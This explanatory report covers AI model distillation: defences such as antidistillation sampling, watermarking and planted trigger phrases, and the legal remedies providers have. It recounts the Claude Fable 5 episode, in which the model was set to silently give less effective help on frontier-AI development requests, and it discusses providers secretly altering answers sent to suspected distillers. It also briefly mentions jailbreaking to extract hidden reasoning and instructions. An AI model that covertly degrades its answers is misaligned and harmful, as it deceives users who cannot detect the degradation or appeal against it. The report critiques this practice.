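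Further training can undo the damage to the student too. Javaheri and colleagues trained a very small student on answers altered by antidistillation sampling, then applied reinforcement learning. At the two weaker settings, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30%, the student performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. It also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers still taught it something. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept even the 10% loss, because customers would move to a competitor with a better model.

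These experiments used small models and mostly school or competition maths, where a distiller can easily check the final answer. A distiller would find it harder to filter out altered answers to legal or medical questions. But the provider would also find it harder to tell whether the alterations had harmed its own customers, so it isn't clear which side would benefit.

Newer defences try to keep working after a distiller cleans the answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents a method that alters the style and structure of the reasoning. Its effect on a student's arithmetic persisted after the text was run through DIPPER, a tool that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. But DIPPER is old, and a distiller today could have a general language model rewrite each answer from scratch. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) focuses on the customer,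 and argues that researchers should judge a defended teacher by whether its reasoning is still fluent and usable, as well as by its accuracy.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Customers may object to altered answers even when the alteration affects very few of them. Anthropic learned this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, disclosed that Fable would sometimes deliberately give less effective help without telling the user.

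Accounts differ on whether this measure was aimed at distillation or at people using Claude to develop rival models. The system card's original wording shows that it was aimed at model development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced that wording before Anthropic changed it. The silent measure applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the software that trains a large model or designing AI chips. The card contrasted it with Anthropic's "interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts", which users could see. The change log in the revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) also refers to the "initial version of our frontier LLM development safeguards".

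The silent measure concerned people who wanted Claude's help with their engineering, whereas a distiller wants Claude's answers as training data. Anthropic said it worried that it might speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. The silent measure is easy to confuse with measures against distillation because both hinder competitors, and a heading in the revised card calls it "competitive use safeguards".

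Anthropic listed three ways to make the model's help less effective. It could change the instructions that reached the model, add numbers to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or attach a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. Anthropic expected these changes to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

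The small share did not reassure people, because nobody could tell whether they were in it. An engineer who got poor advice on chip design would not know whether Claude had made a mistake, the question was too hard or Anthropic had weakened the answer. A customer wrongly caught by the measure would not have known to appeal. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to use visible, if frustrating, filters for cybersecurity and biology, but called the development safeguard "the damaging part of the safety story".

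Anthropic backed down within two days, telling WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance ..." (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It said flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would see this every time. API customers would get a refusal with a reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the original policy "a serious mistake" and accepted that Anthropic had fixed it. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals.

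Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy applies to distillation too. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the company has to spend time making it robust. They can't test an invisible one this way, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. The argument is sound, but it depends on customers trusting the company to choose its targets well, and in June many did not.

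Anthropic had intervened silently before Fable 5. Libon and colleagues report that a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed that in some sessions Anthropic's API added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A competitor that trained on records of those sessions might have taught its own model to call these tools. Unlike the Fable measure, this was a defence against distillation.

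### Altering only the suspects' answers

Three months after Anthropic's apology, the US government recommended secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The immediate actions in the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI include "Subtly alter responses", according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Edwards (2026) explains in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* that the aim is to make the outputs less valuable for training.

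Altering a distiller's answers has advantages over banning its account. A banned distiller knows that the provider has noticed it, and can open a new account the same day. A distiller that receives altered answers may keep paying for bad data and find out only when its student model performs badly. Even a distiller with no specific suspicions has to spend time checking the answers. Most customers would never receive an altered answer, whereas antidistillation sampling, as its inventors tested it, makes every answer worse.

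A careful distiller could still detect the alteration by repeating 1% of its prompts through a second group of accounts and comparing the answers, which would add only 1% to its bill. It could also run the code it receives, or check mathematical answers against known solutions. Jiang's results suggest that mixing in wrong answers does little harm to a student's maths or programming, even when the distiller checks nothing.

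Altered answers are most likely to hurt people who don't know they are sharing an account with a distiller, such as students and programmers who use proxy resellers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed replies from Anthropic's model on to its own customers. If Anthropic had planted subtle errors in those replies, people who thought they were using Kimi would have received them. A less instructive answer might do them little harm, but a hidden bug in a payment system could do a great deal.

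Classifiers also make mistakes. If only about a fifth of the flags were right, as in the earlier example where distillation was very rare, about four out of five altered answers would go to honest customers, who would have no way of knowing. Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce this risk, but with strong evidence the provider could close the account instead.

Anthropic's visible fallback gives some of the same protection without deceiving anyone. When Fable's classifiers detect a distillation attempt in Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers instead and the user is told, so the distiller collects a weaker model's answers. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which work the same way, reportedly stopped a rival from copying its cyber skills. An honest customer who triggers the fallback by mistake still gets a correct answer from a good model, and can complain.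 But the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a distiller may lose little by learning from Opus.

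## Can a company prove that a rival's model was trained on its outputs?

Account and network records can show who collected a provider's outputs, but not whether anyone trained a model on them. To show that, the provider needs evidence from the rival's model. A court would want this evidence before enforcing a contract, and a government should want it before imposing sanctions. A false accusation could cost an innocent company its customers. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that companies accusing others of distillation lacked statistically sound ways to support the claim.

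### How a watermark works

A provider can prepare for such a dispute by watermarking its outputs, which means hiding a pattern in the text that a program can later test for. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to pick a random part of the vocabulary. It slightly raises the logits of the tokens in that part, so the model chooses them more often than it otherwise would. The favoured tokens change with the previous token, so readers don't see the same words keep recurring.

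Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists, count the favoured tokens in a text and calculate

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of favoured tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. A writer who doesn't know the key would use γT favoured tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. In one example, the text had 36 tokens and each list covered a quarter of the vocabulary, so an unmarked text would contain about 9 favoured tokens. The example text contained 28, which gives z = 19/2.6, or about 7.3. Unmarked text scores above 4 about three times in 100,000.

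The method works only where several words could plausibly come next. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama", whichever words the key favours.

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, a key determines the random choice between them, so Claude doesn't use either word more often overall. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google's evaluation of about 20 million Gemini responses found no significant drop in users' ratings. Text that customers get through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also carries the mark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, so a distiller can't avoid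 it by buying access there.

Anthropic started watermarking too late to confirm any of the campaigns counted in its September report, all of which ended by July. The watermark is also weak in code, which distillers often want. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes tests of the open-source version of SynthID on two open-weight models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector identified 39% of 200-token prose passages. It did barely better than chance on code.

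### How a student inherits the mark

If the key makes the teacher slightly more likely to write "warm" after "is", a student model trained on many of the teacher's answers will learn the same tendency, even if its developer knows nothing about the key. Thousands of these tendencies add up to a faint copy of the watermark.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, gave the first strong evidence that training on a model's watermarked outputs can be detected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers, and varied the share that came from a watermarked model. They measured the evidence by its p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong if the Llama model had never seen watermarked text. With access to the Llama model's weights, they got a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when only 5% of the training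 data was watermarked. With access only to its answers, they needed about 10%.

If the provider had kept a copy of the answers it sent to the rival, 1% was enough even without access to the weights, because the provider could look for the phrases it had sent. A provider that has traced a distiller's accounts can therefore run a much stronger test than one that only suspects a model was trained on its outputs.

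The same experiments show that such a test can easily implicate an innocent company. In one version, a student model that had never trained on marked text produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which looks like overwhelming proof. The test questions contained marked text, and the test was counting marked phrases that the student had repeated from them. A judge who saw only the p-value could not easily spot this mistake. Sander and colleagues fixed it by not counting a token when the tokens just before it also appeared in the question.

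A watermark designed to label text may not be the best one for detecting whether another model was trained on that text. A student model trained on watermarked text picked up a very clear mark when the key's choice of token depended on one previous token. The evidence was much weaker, with a p-value of about 0.04, when the choice depended on the previous four, because few four-token sequences appeared often enough in the training data for the student to learn what followed. SynthID's choice also generally depends on the previous four tokens.

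Providers can design watermarks that students learn more easily. Xu and colleagues use a small proxy student to choose which favoured words to promote, concentrating on those a student would probably write anyway. On school arithmetic, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 without further reducing the teacher's accuracy. That is still weak support for a public accusation, because about one innocent model in a hundred would produce a result at least as strong.

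*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a stronger result for a mark built into the teacher's weights. The detector flagged about 80% of passages written by students of marked teachers, compared with 1.4% or less for students of unmarked teachers.

### Testing a rival through its API

The most sensitive published test that needs only a rival's answers comes from *Watermark Basins*, by Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026). The researchers have the teacher answer a set of questions with its real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys never used for customers. They also collect the suspect model's answers to similar questions. For each set of answers, they calculate how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more likely. They then remove the changes that unmarked models have in common, and compare what remains for the suspect with what remains for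 each key.

If the suspect model learned nothing from marked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to be the best match, so it comes first only once in 1,000 tests, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how many of 1,200 student models each test detected at that rate.

| Previous tokens the watermark depends on | Chang and colleagues' test | Sander and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
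| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

These students were small, with at most 8.2 billion parameters, and trained only on marked answers to maths problems. A large laboratory would mix a rival's outputs with much other data. In a trial with the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers carried the mark, and became reliable only at about 75%. The mark was still detectable after reinforcement learning, but further training on ordinary reasoning text made it almost undetectable in the student's answers.

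The mark was still present in those students' weights. Given the weights and the answers the students had trained on, an older test identified 82% of the students at a 1% false-positive rate. This could help American providers, because several of the companies they accuse, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, publish their models' weights.

The provider also has to choose its key before seeing the suspect's answers. If it tried 1,000 keys afterwards, it could expect one to pass by luck. Depositing the key with an independent body beforehand would prevent this. The key must stay secret even during a dispute, because *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) warns that someone could forge a company's watermark to damage its reputation.

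### Marks in reasoning and conversation

Rewording answers before training can remove word-level marks. The provider would then have to rely on its account records and any marks in the answers' meaning or the model's behaviour.

Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method, which can also spoil reasoning traces for training, to plant a secret phrase of the form "trigger = target" in 10% of a teacher model's traces. For example, a provider might plant "grey heron = 17", then later prompt the suspect model with "grey heron" and check whether it answered "17". The table shows how often this identified a student model, depending on how many questions the provider asked.

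| Student | Identified with 5 questions | Identified with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions | Identified by favoured words, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 88% |

The comparison puts tests for favoured words at a disadvantage, since they usually need thousands of answers. An older method, which swaps words for synonyms, identified nearly every model trained on the provider's outputs, but it also raised false alarms in at least 76% of tests on models that weren't. The false-alarm rates for the planted phrase come from only 100 trials each, so the true rate could be as high as about 3% even where no false alarms occurred. A better reason to trust the method is that a model not trained on the outputs would be unlikely to connect a heron with 17. A judge could also follow this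 evidence without any statistics. But the provider has to put the phrase somewhere its customers can see, and the leading American providers no longer show full reasoning traces.

A model's habit can also serve as a mark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a question about what the user was trying to do, then trained 63 small student models on those answers under various conditions. The table shows how often the students asked such a question.

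| Student | Trained on unmarked answers | Habit in about 20% of answers | Habit in nearly all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.0% | 15.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.7% | 32.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 0.8B | 1.7% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

Twenty people who tried the marked and unmarked versions rated them about equally. Rewording the questions put to the teacher weakened the habit but did not remove it. Yang and colleagues didn't test rewording the teacher's answers.

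The low rates in the first column may not hold for commercial models. All the students began as base models, which have had no training as assistants. Many finished chatbots already ask follow-up questions, so an auditor would need to know how often the rival's model would have asked them if it hadn't been trained on the company's outputs. Only the rival could train that version.

A student model can pick up a mark even if it never trains on the teacher's text. According to *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a teacher that only scores a student's answers can pass on a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. A provider could use such a mark as evidence against a rival that uses its model as a grader.

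### When a model gives the wrong name

Many accusations of copying start when a model gives a rival's name as its own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and within hours some users who asked it in Chinese what model it was were told that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. People joked that Anthropic had copied the companies it was accusing. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) collects users' reports of this answer, including one from a user who saw it on Anthropic's official API.

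ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, an undated set of test results, gives a better idea of how often Opus 4.8 misidentified itself. The model named itself correctly every time in English but only 67.3% of the time in simplified Chinese. Across ten languages, it was wrong in 4.5% of answers, and more than half of the wrong answers named DeepSeek.

Gjorgjievski thinks the most likely cause is Chinese web text. People post their conversations with chatbots, and developers publish examples in which a model introduces itself as Qwen. A model trained on enough of this text may learn that "I am Qwen" is the usual answer to "Who are you?" in Chinese. Some users may also have bought access from resellers who were secretly sending their requests to Qwen.

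He also argues, less convincingly, that a distilled model would give the wrong name every time, whereas Claude's answers varied. But models generate their words partly at random, and a model distilled on Chinese answers might well make the mistake mainly in Chinese. Copying remains possible, but accidental training on web pages explains the episode just as well. DeepSeek gave the same explanation for the OpenAI answers in its training data, and anyone who accepts it for Claude should consider it for DeepSeek too.

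The value of any such sign depends on how much more common it is among copies than among other models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company copied its rival. If 60% of copies give the rival's name, and so do 30% of models that have only read the web, finding that the company's model gives that name raises the chance to only 18%. A positive result from a watermark test that catches 79% of copies and flags 0.1% of other models would raise it to 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 named itself correctly in every ZenMux test, but a correct name also proves little, because a developer can easily train a model to give one.

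Shared phrases have the same weakness. Anthropic says that AI models in general overuse the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y", so these habits don't show which model a rival trained on. Yang and colleagues think accidental similarities of style can support the evidence from a planted mark but not replace it. Two models may also make the same mistake because both learned it from the same website. A shared error is much stronger evidence if the provider invented it. For example, Anthropic described nonexistent tools in some Claude Code sessions, and it would be hard to find an innocent explanation if a rival's model tried to use one of them.

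Researchers can also compare models statistically without planting anything. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then measured how well each suspect model predicted the teacher's text and checked which group it resembled. They identified every distilled suspect at a 2% false-positive rate. But the suspects had only 3 billion parameters, and training comparison models for a system the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more.

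### Who could rely on which evidence?

Weak signs, such as a wrong name or a familiar phrase, can be reason enough for a provider to investigate an account. Journalists and customers can check for these signs too, but the signs aren't enough to conclude that a company copied anything.

An independent auditor with the watermark key could establish that a model had learned from marked text, but not how the developer got that text. The developer might have used fake accounts, bought a dataset or collected web pages that Claude helped to write. It might also have trained on the outputs of another company's model that had learned from Claude, since a model trained on watermarked text can reproduce the watermark in its own. Current tests are insensitive, which helps a little. If a test works only when most of the training answers carry the mark, a few stray web pages are unlikely to trigger it.

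A provider would probably have to combine a mark with its account records to persuade a court that a particular company had broken its contract. It could plant a different secret phrase in the answers it sent to each group of suspected accounts. If one of those phrases turned up in a rival's model, the provider could link the model to the group that had received it, though the rival could still say it had bought the data from someone else. The rival's own training records would be better evidence than any statistical test, if the court could obtain them.

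A government may be willing to impose sanctions based on evidence it keeps secret, as the US agencies did when they listed the models that Chinese companies had allegedly copied. Other governments would have more reason to join in if their own experts could repeat the test, but to test for a watermark they would need the provider's key or an auditor they trusted to hold it.

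## Do terms of service and intellectual property law protect model behaviour?

A provider that can prove a rival trained on its outputs still needs a legal claim. The obvious one is breach of contract, because everyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms of service. Providers might also try copyright, patent, trade secret or computer misuse law, but legislators wrote these laws for other kinds of copying.

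### What the contracts forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual ChatGPT users, the agreement OpenAI offered to businesses in May 2025, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers may not do | Use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with some exceptions | Use the service to build a competing product or service, including a competing model |
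| Who owns the outputs | The customer | The customer | The customer, if it obeys the terms |
| Can the provider claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the ban? | The terms don't rule it out | Yes | No |
| Limit on what that customer could owe | None stated | 12 months' fees, unless the breach was wilful or grossly negligent | 12 months' fees |

OpenAI's terms restrict what customers do with outputs, while Anthropic's restrict the purpose for which customers use the service. If a shop used a model to answer its customers' emails, saved the answers, and a year later decided to train a rival model on them, that training would clearly break OpenAI's terms. Under Anthropic's wording, the shop could argue that it had no intention of building a rival model when it used the service.

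In another way Anthropic's ban is broader, because it covers competing products as well as competing models. A start-up that used Claude to build a rival to Anthropic's programming tool without Anthropic's approval could break the terms even without training a model.

Google's terms for its Gemini API also bar customers from developing competing models. OpenAI has allowed businesses some exceptions. Its *Business Terms* (2023) let them use outputs to train models that mainly sort or classify data, such as spam filters.

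### What a provider can do about a breach

The simplest remedy is to close the account, which doesn't require going to court. Anthropic may suspend any customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban. A company can generally choose whom it serves, so this remedy works even if no court would enforce the ban.

Winning damages is much harder. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) studied whether American courts would enforce AI developers' terms of use. They found that no developer had yet asked a court for money or an injunction over a breach, and they think bans on competing models are the terms least likely to survive a challenge.

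One problem for a provider is proving its loss. The distiller has already paid for the answers, so the provider's loss is the business the copy takes away. If a rival model took $100 million of sales from Anthropic, Anthropic would have to show how much of that the rival would have won anyway through its low price, its developer's own research and the outputs of other companies' models. That would be hard, because even people who train models disagree about how much distillation contributes.

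Anthropic's own contract also limits what it could recover. The contract excludes lost profits for both sides and caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. At list price and 10,000 tokens per exchange, the campaign that Anthropic reported in June would have cost Alibaba about $5.8 million. If Anthropic won a claim over every account, it could recover at most about that much again, bringing Alibaba's total cost for the data to about twice the list price.

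California law, which governs most of these contracts, doesn't let a company limit its liability for its own fraud. Anthropic might therefore avoid the limit by suing for fraud over the false names on the accounts. OpenAI is better prepared for this kind of dispute because its business agreement expressly lets it claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the ban.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A laboratory that buys access from a proxy reseller, or transcripts from a data vendor, may never have accepted the provider's terms. Anthropic forbids its customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, which gives it a claim against the reseller, but the reseller may be a shell company with no money. Anthropic could also claim that the laboratory encouraged the breach, though Henderson and Lemley expect most such claims to fail.

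If the defendant is in China, the provider also has to collect the money there. Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, but China has joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce most foreign arbitration awards. Both companies' contracts send disputes to arbitration, so Anthropic could in principle collect an award against Alibaba in China. It would first have to persuade the arbitrator that Alibaba was a party to contracts accepted under other names.

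Both contracts also let the provider ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. An injunction could end a campaign that was still running, but it would do less about a finished model, especially one whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Could copyright law cancel the ban?

The US Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. Because contract law is state law, a company may not be able to use a contract to forbid copying material that Congress has left free for anyone to copy.

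American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract claim about copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the two sides. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim because it was really a claim about copying. Genius, a website where fans transcribed song lyrics, had accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did.

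Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation. One important difference is that Google showed the transcriptions to the public, while a distiller trains on the answers and need not publish them. A court could decide that a promise not to build a rival is different from a promise not to copy.

Henderson and Lemley also rely on *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X sued, although the posts belonged to its users. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was trying to create a private copyright system by imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people. Henderson and Lemley say his reasoning fits the ban on competing models, because providers tell customers that they own the outputs and then try to control what customers do with them.

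The facts differ here too, because anyone could read the posts on X, whereas Claude sends each answer only to the account that asked for it. Alsup also said he was not concerned with contracts that two sophisticated companies negotiate. A provider would therefore have a better chance against a large business that had negotiated its own agreement than against someone who clicked "I agree". The appeals court that covers California has not clearly taken a side, so the outcome of a case there is hard to predict.

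### Is the ban anti-competitive?

Competition law usually lets a company refuse to deal with a rival. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that analysed LinkedIn users' public profiles, a federal judge rejected hiQ's argument that competition law required LinkedIn to give it access. Courts are more suspicious when a company deals only with those who promise not to compete with it. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge refused to dismiss a claim that LinkedIn had given companies better access to its data if they signed such promises.

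Henderson and Lemley call the bans on competing models "anticompetitive on their face". They point out that states which allow agreements not to compete usually limit how long they last and where they apply, but the AI companies' bans have no such limits. They add that California makes these agreements void. The rule is less strict between businesses, because California's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should weigh such an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

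A provider could argue in that weighing that its ban does little harm, since a developer who can't learn from Claude can learn from an open-weight model whose licence allows it. The argument is weaker if all the leading providers impose the same ban. A start-up might then have no frontier model it could lawfully learn from, even though no single company had shut it out. Anthropic's ban is also harder to defend than OpenAI's, because it covers products that have nothing to do with copying a model.

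Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss reforms that go further than case-by-case challenges, including voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that fill their contracts with unenforceable ones. Such a penalty would matter because an unenforceable ban can still influence people. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and expect some businesses to obey simply to avoid a long lawsuit.

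### Copyright and patents

Copyright would be more useful to a provider than a contract because it binds everyone, but in the United States it usually doesn't cover a model's answers. It requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). A customer who edits an answer heavily may own copyright in the result, but in a distillation case that customer would be the distiller, so the copyright would not help the provider.

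Both companies' contracts also give the customer whatever rights the provider has in the outputs. Anthropic does so only if the customer obeys the terms, so it could argue that it kept any rights in the outputs a distiller obtained, but it probably had none.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers even a model's weights, because an automatic process sets them. Whether it does makes little difference to distillation, which doesn't copy the weights.

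Another American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. It doesn't seem to forbid tricking a model into revealing its reasoning, even though OpenAI and Anthropic encrypt that reasoning. The reasoning has no human author either, so the encryption isn't protecting a copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting round a model's safeguards is not the kind of circumvention this law forbids.

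A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even people who came up with it independently. A provider could patent a new way of training models, but a distiller who trains on the resulting model's answers by ordinary methods would not be using that invention. The leading laboratories haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents, according to Sokhansanj. A patent application also has to explain how the invention works, which may reveal more than a provider wants its rivals to know.

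### Can an answer be a trade secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American law forbids acquiring one by improper means, such as misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it.

A model's ordinary answers are weak candidates for trade secret protection because the provider sells them to anyone with an account. Anthropic's claim would be even weaker because its contract says that outputs are the customer's confidential information.

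The best precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), from the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Compulife offered the public life insurance quotes from a secret database. A competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many could still be theft of a trade secret, because a program can gather far more than a person could.

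A provider could argue that a model's behaviour is like Compulife's database, because each answer reveals a little and a distiller with thousands of accounts takes far more than any ordinary customer would. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing collection, and the competitor ended up with a large part of it. A model writes a new answer to each question, and a distiller must still use those answers to train another model that only approximates the original. That looks more like reverse engineering. Sokhansanj also thinks *Compulife* doesn't cover mass distillation, partly because the case involved allegations of copied software code.

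Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the legal position would be different if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. That same month, however, distillers extracted protected reasoning from OpenAI's model. OpenAI doesn't sell that reasoning to anyone and takes steps to protect it. A defendant could argue that the protection was inadequate because the original safeguards often failed in OpenAI's own test. But trade secret law requires reasonable steps, and a secret can qualify even if someone has obtained it.

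No court has settled whether talking a model into revealing a secret counts as improper. *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in 2025, raised the question. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, accused a rival of using a doctor's identity to gain access and then prompting the system to reveal its hidden instructions. This appears to be the recent jailbreaking suit that Sokhansanj says settled before a ruling on the merits. Observers had thought its trade secret claim highly questionable. The suit also concerned instructions written by people, so even a win for OpenEvidence would have done little to clarify the law on using a model's answers for training.

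### When is evading a ban a computer crime?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it also lets victims sue. For years many courts let website owners use the act against anyone who broke their terms of service.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court largely ruled out using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to enforce terms of service. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not violated the act, because his job gave him access to that information, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who opens an account honestly and then uses the model's outputs to train a rival is in much the same position, having broken a rule about use without accessing anything off limits.

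A banned user no longer has permission to use the service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that covers California held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. The company had also bypassed a block on its network address. Breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough by itself. A provider can therefore strengthen a later case by closing a suspected distiller's accounts and telling it directly that it may no longer use the service.

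Sokhansanj considers this act the most promising legal route against mass distillation, and points to *United States v. Cuomo*. The defendants used a public state website, but got past its login by entering other people's details and took protected records. The appeals court in New York upheld their convictions. Distillers also get past a check by pretending to be someone else. But the answers they receive are written for the account they use and are not another person's private records, so a defence lawyer would say that they took nothing protected.

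The Supreme Court also left open whether only technical barriers count or whether written rules can count too. The question matters for a Chinese company that has never had an account. If the company uses someone else's passport to get past Anthropic's identity check, it has defeated a technical barrier. If only a policy on supported countries bars it, a court might treat its access as an ordinary breach of terms.

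Companies that sue under the act must generally show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Anthropic could easily spend that much investigating fraudulent accounts. It probably couldn't count sales it lost to a copy, because the Court in *Van Buren* read "loss" as covering technological harm, such as damaged files.

Older claims for interfering with someone's property have a similar limit. In California, a website owner has to show harm to the computers themselves. In November 2024 a judge let X proceed with such a claim because X alleged that Bright Data's automated collection had caused server failures. The campaign that Anthropic reported in June averaged about seven requests a second, a negligible load for a large AI service.

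### How European and Chinese law differ

A European court might be more willing than an American one to enforce a contractual ban on competing models. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website's owner could use its terms to restrict copying from a database that had no other legal protection. An American court might well have found that copyright law displaced such terms. EU competition law could still make the ban void.

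The EU also has a special right for databases, which protects investment in collecting material even if the result isn't creative. It probably wouldn't help AI companies, because a model creates its answers, and the same court held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that the right covers the cost of gathering existing data but not of creating new data.

China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, seems to fit the alleged campaigns quite well. It forbids a business from using fraud or evading technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Using fake accounts and proxies could count as fraud or evasion. But Anthropic would have to persuade a Chinese court that it still "holds" answers it has sold, and that it deserves protection in a country it refuses to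 serve.

### Why has nobody sued?

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued a rival over distillation. Providers have taken their complaints to the press and to governments instead. At the end of September, for example, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Arbitration is usually private, so there could be claims that outsiders don't know about.

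The weakness of the law is one likely reason. Henderson and Lemley suggest another, which is that winning could hurt the provider. AI companies train on text from websites, and many websites now forbid this in their terms of service. If OpenAI persuaded a court that such terms are binding, the websites could use the ruling against OpenAI. Lichtenberg mentions that Anthropic already faces a suit over its collection of posts from Reddit. Reddit's claims include breach of its user agreement, so if Anthropic sued a distiller for breach of contract, it might have to argue for such terms in one case and against them in the other.

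### Should providers have a new right in their outputs?

Legislators could fill these gaps by giving providers a property right in their models' outputs. A property right binds everyone, so a provider could use it against a laboratory that had bought transcripts and never accepted the provider's terms. The provider could also ask a court to stop the sale of a model trained on its outputs, without having to show how many customers it had lost. Arrow's worry that markets spend too little on invention gives the proposal some economic support.

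Such a right might even make providers more open, because a provider that could sue anyone who trained on its model's reasoning would have less need to hide that reasoning from customers.

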